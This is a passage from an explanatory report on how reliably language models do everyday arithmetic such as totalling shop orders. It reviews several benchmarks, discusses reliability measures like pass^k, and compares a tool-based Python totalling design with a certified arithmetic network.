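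Using words instead of symbols barely changed the models' scores when the operation was obvious. In the original test, the arithmetic questions ask for "a + b" and the context questions ask for "a plus b", and each model's two scores are within about two points of each other.

Scores were 2.5 to 6.6 points lower when the numbers had different lengths. This would fit the misaligned digits that Bie and colleagues found in long sums. The difference could matter a little for orders, since a running total often has more digits than the next price.

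NumericBench also tests lookup. For example, a model must find the position at which −3095 first appears in a list, or the position of the smallest number between positions 20 and 80. Each question has eight answer choices, so guessing would score 12.5%. In early 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered 47.2% of the lookup questions about number lists correctly, and the largest Llama 3.1 model answered 44.6%. On weather tables of about 27,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

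GPT-5.4's 98.3% on lists of 100 numbers suggests a large improvement, though the original lists were longer on average. Claude's 33.9% is hard to reconcile with FinSheet-Bench, where the same model was among the best and simple lookups rarely failed. Part of the difference may be that NumericBench's questions are about positions, so a model has to count through a bare list. In a price list, it can find the word "stapler" and read the number beside it.

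### Five hundred everyday calculations

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, in *The ORCA Benchmark*, tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 questions of the kind people type into online calculators. They covered topics such as interest, body mass index, lottery odds and building materials, and left out the most trivial questions. They wrote new questions partly because earlier research had found signs that GPT-4 had seen problems like those in GSM8K during training.

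| Model | All 500 questions | 43 finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ChatGPT-5, free version | 49.4% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 41.9% |

All five models are now several releases old. The researchers used the companies' ordinary chat pages and don't report whether any of the models ran code.

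They also sorted the wrong answers by cause. On average, the models got 45.5% of the questions wrong, which gives the last column.

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% | 15.8% |
| Calculation | 33.4% | 15.2% |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Wrong input value | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Other | 2.0% | 0.9% |

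Euronews (2025) grouped the two largest error categories as "sloppy math", in which the AI understands the question and the formula but gets the computation wrong. That would mean arithmetic causes 68% of the errors, but this conclusion depends on how the researchers marked the answers, and some of their examples don't support it.

Four of the seven authors give Omni Calculator as their affiliation. The company runs a calculator website, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots can't replace calculators. Its own calculators also supplied the reference answers. A chatbot's answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculator's result exactly, to the number of decimals on display. (If an answer had too few decimals, the researchers asked once for more.)

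It is fair to require exact answers to questions about money. One question asks for the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit earning 5% a year, compounded weekly. The right answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5's answer was $16.38 too high, which the researchers classed as a calculation error, and DeepSeek's was $1.82 too low, which they classed as a rounding error.

Rounding the final balance to the cent can't change it by $1.82, so if rounding caused the error, DeepSeek must have lost precision earlier. Shortening the weekly rate from 0.0009615… to 0.00096, for example, lowers the balance by $6.46. Many of the "rounding" errors may therefore be real mistakes in the working, which a customer would notice.

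In the retirement example, someone aged 35 has $40,000 saved and adds $500 a month until 67, earning 7% a year compounded annually. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues explain that Grok calculated that the first $40,000 would grow to about $348,659 instead of $348,610.83, but that accounts for only $48 of the $46,292 difference.

The rest comes from an assumption about when the money arrives. The reference answer treats each year's savings as a single payment of $6,000 at the end of the year:

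40,000 × 1.07³² + 6,000 × (1.07³² − 1) / 0.07 = 1,009,919.76.

If the $6,000 arrives at the start of each year instead, the second term is 7% larger and the total is $1,056,211.38. This matches Grok's answer to the cent, so its final arithmetic was exact. If the payments earned interest from the month they arrived, the total would be about $1,030,900. The question doesn't say which method to use, so there is no single correct total, as with the discount on the stationery order.

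Another question gives the current in a circuit with seven LEDs as 5 milliamps. The reference answer is based on 5 milliamps in total, while Claude used 5 milliamps for each LED and got an answer seven times as large. The researchers count this as a wrong input value, but the question can be read either way.

Their explanation of ChatGPT-5's error on a lottery question doesn't work either. The model gave the odds as 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521. They say it miscounted the possible draws as 2,265,690,666, but that count would make the odds about 1 in 5.4 million. The answer is still wrong, but the cause of the error is unclear. In a side test of whether models could correct themselves, which didn't affect the scores, they told the model that the correct value of x was −1.629, but in the equations they quote it is −1.429.

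These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how many of the 500 questions have similar problems. They suggest that the error categories are rough, and the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too low.

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. The reported correlation between Claude and DeepSeek implies that Claude was wrong on about 88% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong, compared with 55% of all questions. Hard questions would produce this pattern, but so would questions whose reference answer depends on an unstated assumption.

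Even if every error label were right, using a perfect calculator to eliminate all rounding and calculation errors would have raised the models' average accuracy to only about 85%.

### One, two and three operations

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, April 2026) makes it easier to separate reading from calculating. The study tested 17 models on the vital signs of 200 hospital patients, with up to 50 records per patient. The models had to write out their steps, and their answers had to match exactly.

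Some questions need one operation, such as subtracting the lower blood pressure from the upper one. Converting a temperature to Fahrenheit takes two. The three-operation questions include mean arterial pressure, which for a blood pressure of 120 over 80 is

80 + (120 − 80) / 3 = 93.3.

The table shows results for records written as doctors' notes, with 200 questions for each number of operations. The last column is the cube of the one-operation accuracy, which is the accuracy to expect on three operations if all errors came from the operations themselves and occurred independently.

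| Model | One | Two | Three | Three, if errors compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.5% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 95.5% | 84.5% | 68.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.0% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 40.5% |

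Gemma and Llama did much better on questions with three operations than they would if errors compounded with each operation. This is probably because many of their errors, such as reading the wrong value from the notes, happen only once per question. Qwen3-8B without reasoning did much worse than predicted. It may have struggled to remember the formula rather than to do the arithmetic, because the questions ask for mean arterial pressure by name and leave the model to recall how to calculate it.

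Nguyen and colleagues also presented the same measurements as structured records, with a label for every value. The questions and calculations stayed the same, so any extra errors with the notes must come from reading them. GPT-5 got 2.7% of the arithmetic questions wrong with structured records and 6.5% wrong with notes, so more than half of its errors with notes came from the format. For GPT-4.1-mini, the error rate rose from 3.3% to 7.5%.

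Errors in the benchmark may explain some of this. The researchers checked 100 of the generated notes by hand and found errors in four, such as a value in the wrong place. These errors probably don't explain much of GPT-5's increase, since it still found 98.75% of single values in the notes.

Counting was much harder than calculating. One type of question asks how many of a patient's records meet some condition, such as a fast heart rate. GPT-5 answered 78.6% of these correctly from structured records and 62.2% from notes. A shop's rules can require the same kind of count, for example if a discount applies to every item over $10.

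Abbreviations and missing units made counting even harder for the weaker models. When "heart rate 80 bpm" became something like "hr 80", Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 82.1% to 79.2%. A small model might have similar trouble with a price list that says "nbk 3.75" instead of "notebook $3.75".

The study also suggests that fine-tuning a model on a shop's own material could make its arithmetic worse. MediPhi, a medical version of Phi-3.5-mini, answered 22.0% of the arithmetic questions correctly with structured records, compared with 75.8% for the original. UltraMedical, another medical model, whose training included written reasoning, did better than its base model on structured records (66.7% versus 60.8%) but much worse on notes (42.7% versus 66.3%). Exact-match scoring could exaggerate these losses if fine-tuning also made a model less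 likely to answer in the requested format.

### Where the 57% comes from

In September 2026, news reports said that AI chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong (see Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, published the figure in its report *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about debt, mortgages, pensions, tax and similar matters, five times each. The 57% figure excludes one retired model.

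These models are much newer than those in the October 2025 test. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time. Paid models passed 51% of the time and free ones 37%. On hard questions, which combine several tax rules and need precise figures, the average pass rate was 12%, and Claude Opus 5 passed 33% of the time.

An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list, so one with the right amount of tax could still fail because it left out the payment date. If an answer needs eight such items and a model includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 43% of its answers will pass, which happens to be the average Saturn found.

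The error types confirm that omissions matter most:

| Reason for failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% |

These add up to 63.9%. Randall gives no figure for arithmetic, but if each failure has only one label, arithmetic accounts for at most the remaining 36.1%. The true share is probably well below that, because the remainder must also include other kinds of mistake. The models passed the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, only 54% of the time.

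Choosing the wrong rule can change a bill even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose the stationery shop charges $4.95 for delivery on orders under $45. An order comes to $47.64 before the discount and $40.49 after it. If the $45 limit applies to the total before the discount, delivery is free and the customer pays $40.49. If it applies to the total after the discount, the customer pays $45.44. The model has to work out which rule the shop intends, and a calculator doesn't help with that.

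### How much of the failure is arithmetic

About a third of the failures in the October 2025 test were calculation errors in the narrow sense. Including rounding errors raises the share to two-thirds, but if the retirement example is typical, at least some of those answers rest on a different assumption. In the clinical study, arithmetic accounts for at most roughly 40% of GPT-5's errors with notes, judging by its error rate with structured records, and that 40% also includes forgotten formulas and rounding. For Saturn's questions, the maximum is 36%.

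Arithmetic errors probably cause about a third of 2025 chatbots' failures on everyday questions, and a smaller share of the best current models' failures. The best current models make almost no mistakes on short sums and products when they can write out their steps, but they still often get tax and pension questions wrong.

If a shop gave the model a complete price list and stated its rules for discounts, delivery and rounding, most of the missing facts and unstated assumptions would disappear, so there would be far fewer wrong totals. A larger share of the remaining errors would come from picking the wrong price, missing a line or miscalculating.

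## How can a total be made dependable?

A shop that lets a language model total its orders has to work out how many wrong bills it can accept and what each one costs. Even a model that is right 99% of the time produces about 100 wrong bills in 10,000 orders. An error rate of one in 10,000 would reduce that to about one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) combines error rate and cost in one figure, the cost per success, which is total spending, including failed attempts and review, divided by the number of successes. Suppose the model costs one cent per order and each wrong bill takes $5 of staff time to fix. At 99% accuracy, 10,000 orders cost $100 for the model and $500 for repairs, or about 6.1 cents per correct bill. With only one error in 10,000 orders, the cost falls to about 1.05 cents per correct bill.

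This assumes the shop finds every wrong bill. Customers are probably more likely to complain when a bill is too high than too low, so a shop that only counts complaints will underestimate its error rate.

### What a perfect score proves

Mohsenvand's certified system solved all 220 problems in its test, but a perfect score on 220 problems is weak evidence of a very low error rate. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is again (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to one in twenty:

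(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The solution is close to p = 3/n. Any higher error rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

| Correct answers in a row | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong bills in 10,000 orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 220 | 1.4% | 135 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake, or about 47,000 if one mistake occurs.

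The usual formula for the uncertainty of a percentage is misleading when every trial succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the estimated standard error is then zero, even though the true success rate may be below 100%.

The trials also have to resemble real orders. Testing 30,000 four-line orders reveals little about 40-line orders, and running the same ten orders 3,000 times each reveals little about any others.

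### Errors that repeat

Two models can have the same accuracy and still need different safeguards. Suppose models A and B are both 99% accurate, but A makes mistakes on a random 1% of its attempts, while B always gets the same 1% of orders wrong. If a shop runs every order twice and compares the totals, it will catch nearly all of A's mistakes and none of B's, because B gives the same wrong total both times.

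Repeated runs can tell the two apart. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k needs only one success in k attempts. If a task has had c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in six runs, only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

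Model A has a pass^4 of 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, and model B has 99%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a cause of success or failure, pass^k is at least as high as the average accuracy to the power of k. A large gap between those two values is a sign that the model repeats its errors, so a recount won't catch them.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In November 2026, researchers at Google used a stricter version of this measure in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as one original question and three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout. The models answered each question six times, without web search or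 code.

A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, with four attempts at each of the four prompts. If its chances of answering the four prompts correctly are p₁ to p₄, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing the family is

(p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)⁴.

The score, family pass^4, is the average over all families.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the five, at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest, at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All the top five scored 100% when the measure allowed repeated attempts, so they could solve every family but didn't do so every time.

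GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread very unevenly across families. It got 97.8% of single attempts right. If every attempt had had that same chance of being right, it would have passed only 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. This fits a model that is nearly perfect on most families and unreliable on a few. If all its errors came from the 7.6% of families it failed, it still got about 71% of the attempts in those families right. Finding the kinds of question that cause errors may therefore help more than asking every question twice.

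The headline figure is weak evidence of how well a model adds, though, because only three of the 136 families are about general arithmetic. A model that failed all three could still score almost 98%. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families with images and 57 with text only. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Such mistakes would matter to a shop whose customers send photos of handwritten lists, but not to one that receives its orders as text.

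The exam also overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. People missed some of the questions too. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

The measure suits orders well. For the stationery order, a shop could make three variants, one with the items in reverse order, one with "a dozen pens" instead of "12 pens", and one with notebooks at 3.85. The first two should still come to 40.49 after the discount, and the third to 40.83. Sixteen correct answers would only rule out error rates above about 17%, so the shop would need to test many such families of variants.

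### A program for the sums

A shop can avoid most of these problems by using the model only to turn the customer's message into structured data, meaning a fixed layout that a program can read. The program then looks up the prices and calculates the total.

Suppose a customer writes, "Four notebooks, a dozen pens, a stapler and fifteen folders, please. My code is SAVE15." The model has to produce only this:

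```json
{
  "lines": [
    {"item": "notebook", "quantity": 4},
    {"item": "pen", "quantity": 12},
    {"item": "stapler", "quantity": 1},
    {"item": "folder", "quantity": 15}
  ],
  "discount_code": "SAVE15"
}
```

A short Python program does the rest:

```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP

PRICES = {"notebook": Decimal("3.75"), "pen": Decimal("1.20"),
          "stapler": Decimal("8.49"), "folder": Decimal("0.65")}
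DISCOUNTS = {None: Decimal("0"), "SAVE15": Decimal("0.15")}

def total(order):
    subtotal = sum(PRICES[line["item"]] * line["quantity"]
                   for line in order["lines"])
    due = subtotal * (1 - DISCOUNTS[order["discount_code"]])
    return due.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
```

The program returns 40.49. Its last line rounds the total once, with half a cent going up. A shop that has to round each line of the order separately would round those amounts before adding them.

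The `Decimal` type matters because computers normally store fractions in binary, which can't represent most prices exactly. An item at $1.50 with 15% off costs exactly $1.275, which should round up to $1.28. In binary, the computer gets a value slightly below $1.275, so Python rounds it to $1.27, which is a cent too low.

The same few lines of code work for four items or 400. If the price of notebooks rises to 5.12, the shop changes one entry in the list, and the program computes a new total of 45.15 for the same order. A model fine-tuned on old orders and totals might need new training data to account for the new price.

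An unknown item causes an error instead of a guess. If the model writes "notepad", the lookup fails, and the software can ask the customer what they meant. However, this version would accept a quantity of −2, so the shop should also check that every quantity is a positive whole number.

### The errors that remain

When a program does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors come from misreading the order or from how the model and the program work together. The table shows how each error would affect the stationery order, which should cost 40.49.

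| What goes wrong | Amount charged | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads "folders" as "pens" | 47.51 | Show the items to the customer, and flag any item that appears twice |
| The model reads 12 pens as 2 | 30.29 | Show the quantities, and query unusual ones |
| The model leaves out the stapler | 33.28 | Read the message a second time and compare the lists |
| The model misses the discount code | 47.64 | Search the message for known codes with a program |
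| The model adds up the prices itself | Unpredictable | Run the program on every order, whatever the model decides |
| The model copies 40.49 as 40.94 | 40.94 | Let the program put the total into the reply |
| The customer adds a second stapler after seeing the total | 40.49 instead of 47.71 | Recalculate after every change |

Software can rule out the last three errors, because it can run the program every time and print the result itself. Bie and colleagues saw two of them in their code-execution run, where Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes skipped its tool or miscopied the result.

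Mohsenvand found that a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, given four examples in the prompt, used a calculating tool in 80.9% of the cases where it should have. A version trained for the purpose did so in 98.9%. If that rate held for 10,000 orders, the trained model would work out about 110 totals without the tool. Every order needs a total, so there is no reason to let the model decide whether to use the tool.

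Reading errors are harder to eliminate. The trained model wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of word problems, so about 7% of its answers would be wrong even with perfect arithmetic. A larger model should do better, but one that reads 99.9% of lines correctly would still misread about 200 of 10,000 orders with 20 lines each.

A second reading would catch many of these mistakes if they were random. If each reading independently goes wrong on 1% of orders, both go wrong on one order in 10,000, and an error goes undetected only if both make the same mistake. But a model may misread an ambiguous phrase the same way every time, as model B would. Using a different model for the second reading may only partly help, since the chatbots in the test by Herambourg and colleagues tended to fail on the same questions.

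The customer's confirmation is a more independent check, because the customer knows what they meant to order. It works best if the software shows the items and quantities as well as the total, since few people will notice that 30.29 is wrong without seeing "pens: 2". Some customers will confirm without reading, so this check will miss errors too.

A shop should also measure whether its checks run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline, and recommends reporting it separately for each type of check. For example, a 20-line order might need 20 quantity checks and one check of the final total. If only the check of the total doesn't run, overall coverage is still 95%. Coverage also doesn't measure how good the checks are.

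When the shop tests the whole system, it should compare the order saved in its database with the correct one, not just read the chatbot's reply, because the chatbot could reply with the right total but save the wrong items. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this approach for business tasks. It runs each task 20 times, uses a program to compare the final database with the expected one, and counts technical failures as unsuccessful runs.

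### A network that adds exactly at any length

Mohsenvand tried to make the network itself calculate exactly instead of passing the sums to a calculator. The system, Sketchpad, consists of Qwen3.5-0.8B with about 10 million added trained parameters, and ordinary software that runs the model.

The software writes the problem on a grid of squares. At each step, it gives the model a picture of three squares and the name of an operation. The model returns the result of that step, such as a digit and a carry, and in multiplication it also chooses what to do next. The software writes the result on the grid and moves to the next three squares. The model gets no other input and keeps no memory of earlier steps.

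For the last addition in the stationery order, 37.89 + 9.75, the software would work in cents and line up 3789 and 975. The addition takes five steps:

| Carry in | Digits in the column | Model's output | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 and 5 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 and 7 | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 and 9 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 and a blank | 4 | 4 |
| none | two blanks | stop | |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 4764, or $47.64.

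An addition step has only 242 possible inputs. The carry is either present or absent, and each of the other two squares holds a digit or a blank, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 combinations. Multiplication needs another 1,553 inputs, and subtraction and division another 651, which makes 2,446. Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and then checked its answer to each one. Without this training, the model got only 12 of the 2,446 right.

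This is enough to guarantee the right answer for numbers of any length. If the model has made no mistakes so far, the grid is correct, so the next three squares are one of the 2,446 inputs for which the model gives the correct output. The grid is therefore still correct after that step, and the same argument applies to the next one. A thousand-digit sum has more steps than a four-digit sum but no new kinds of step. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

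The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, its scores for the possible outputs vary slightly with the hardware and with how many problems it processes at once. Mohsenvand therefore measured how far the correct output's score exceeded the next best for each input. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no carry, so an answer can change only if at least one score moves by 1.51 or more. When the model processed several inputs together, no score moved by more than 1.09 in the combinations tested.

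Compressing an early version of the model to save memory changed one margin from +9.4 to −8.9, which made the answer wrong. The guarantee therefore covers only the exact files and hardware that passed the check. The full check takes three and a half minutes on a laptop, but on a new device the software by default repeats only the 10% of checks with the smallest margins, so a user who wants the full guarantee has to request all of them.

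### Why testing can't do the same for a chain of thought

In a chain of thought, each new step can depend on all the earlier ones, so the number of possible inputs has no limit. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough in that case by constructing, for any such set, a network that passes every test and still fails on a longer problem.

The problem in the proof is very simple. The network has to write the letter u at every step and never switch to v. One part of the network finds the right letter and gives it a score of R. Another part, a single attention head, adds a score for the wrong letter,

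4Rk / (E + n),

where n is the number of tokens after the first and k is the number of those that mark a step. E is the weight that the head gives to the first token, and a large E keeps the wrong score low in short texts.

If the longest test has 100 tokens, setting E to 305 keeps the wrong score below R in every test. But the wrong score grows with the length of the text. At step 152 it reaches 4R × 154 / 615, which is just over R, and the network switches to v permanently. If the same network could see only the current letter at each step, it would never make a mistake.

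No one has shown that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other commercial model has a flaw like this. The result is about what tests can prove, and a shop can still estimate a model's error rate on ordinary orders by testing enough of them. Mohsenvand also shows that a chain of thought would be exact at any length if the earlier text could never change a score by more than a small, fixed amount. Passing tests doesn't establish such a limit, so someone would have to derive it from the network itself.

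### Certified network or ordinary calculator?

The certificate covers only the model's steps. Ordinary code lays out the numbers, moves between squares and runs the outer loop of a division, and the Lean proof assumes that this code is correct. However, the software checks at each step that the input is one of the 2,446.

The guarantee also doesn't cover turning an order into calculations. Mohsenvand proves that if every certified calculation is exact, a wrong final answer must come from choosing the wrong operation, passing on the wrong numbers, or combining the results wrongly. On a bill, that could mean adding a discount instead of subtracting it, entering 2 pens instead of 12, or leaving a line out of the total. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of these three errors.

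An ordinary calculator leaves the same three kinds of error, so for a shop the certified network has no advantage in accuracy. It is also much slower than the Python program, which totals the whole order in far less than a thousandth of a second. Each step of the network takes about a tenth of a second on a laptop, so the three additions in the stationery order alone would take about 1.5 seconds. The median time was 2.0 seconds for sums and differences of up to 20 digits, and 7.0 seconds for divisions to ten decimal places.

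Training the model to use its own calculator also made it slightly worse at reasoning. On 1,069 school maths problems not used in its development, the trained version solved 49.1% and the original 54.9%. The loss appeared even on problems where it didn't use the calculator. A shop with its own calculator can instead choose whichever model reads orders best, without retraining it.

The certified network is more interesting as evidence about procedures. The models trained by Lee and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues made mistakes when copying digits. In Sketchpad, the software keeps track of the numbers and the place, so the model has to supply only the individual steps. The model has in effect memorised a table of 2,446 answers, which is enough to carry out an exact procedure when combined with the software.

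A calculator program also needs testing, mainly of its rules, because its addition is very unlikely to be wrong. The stationery order is a useful test case because a total of 40.50 or 40.47 instead of 40.49 would mean the program rounds in the wrong place.
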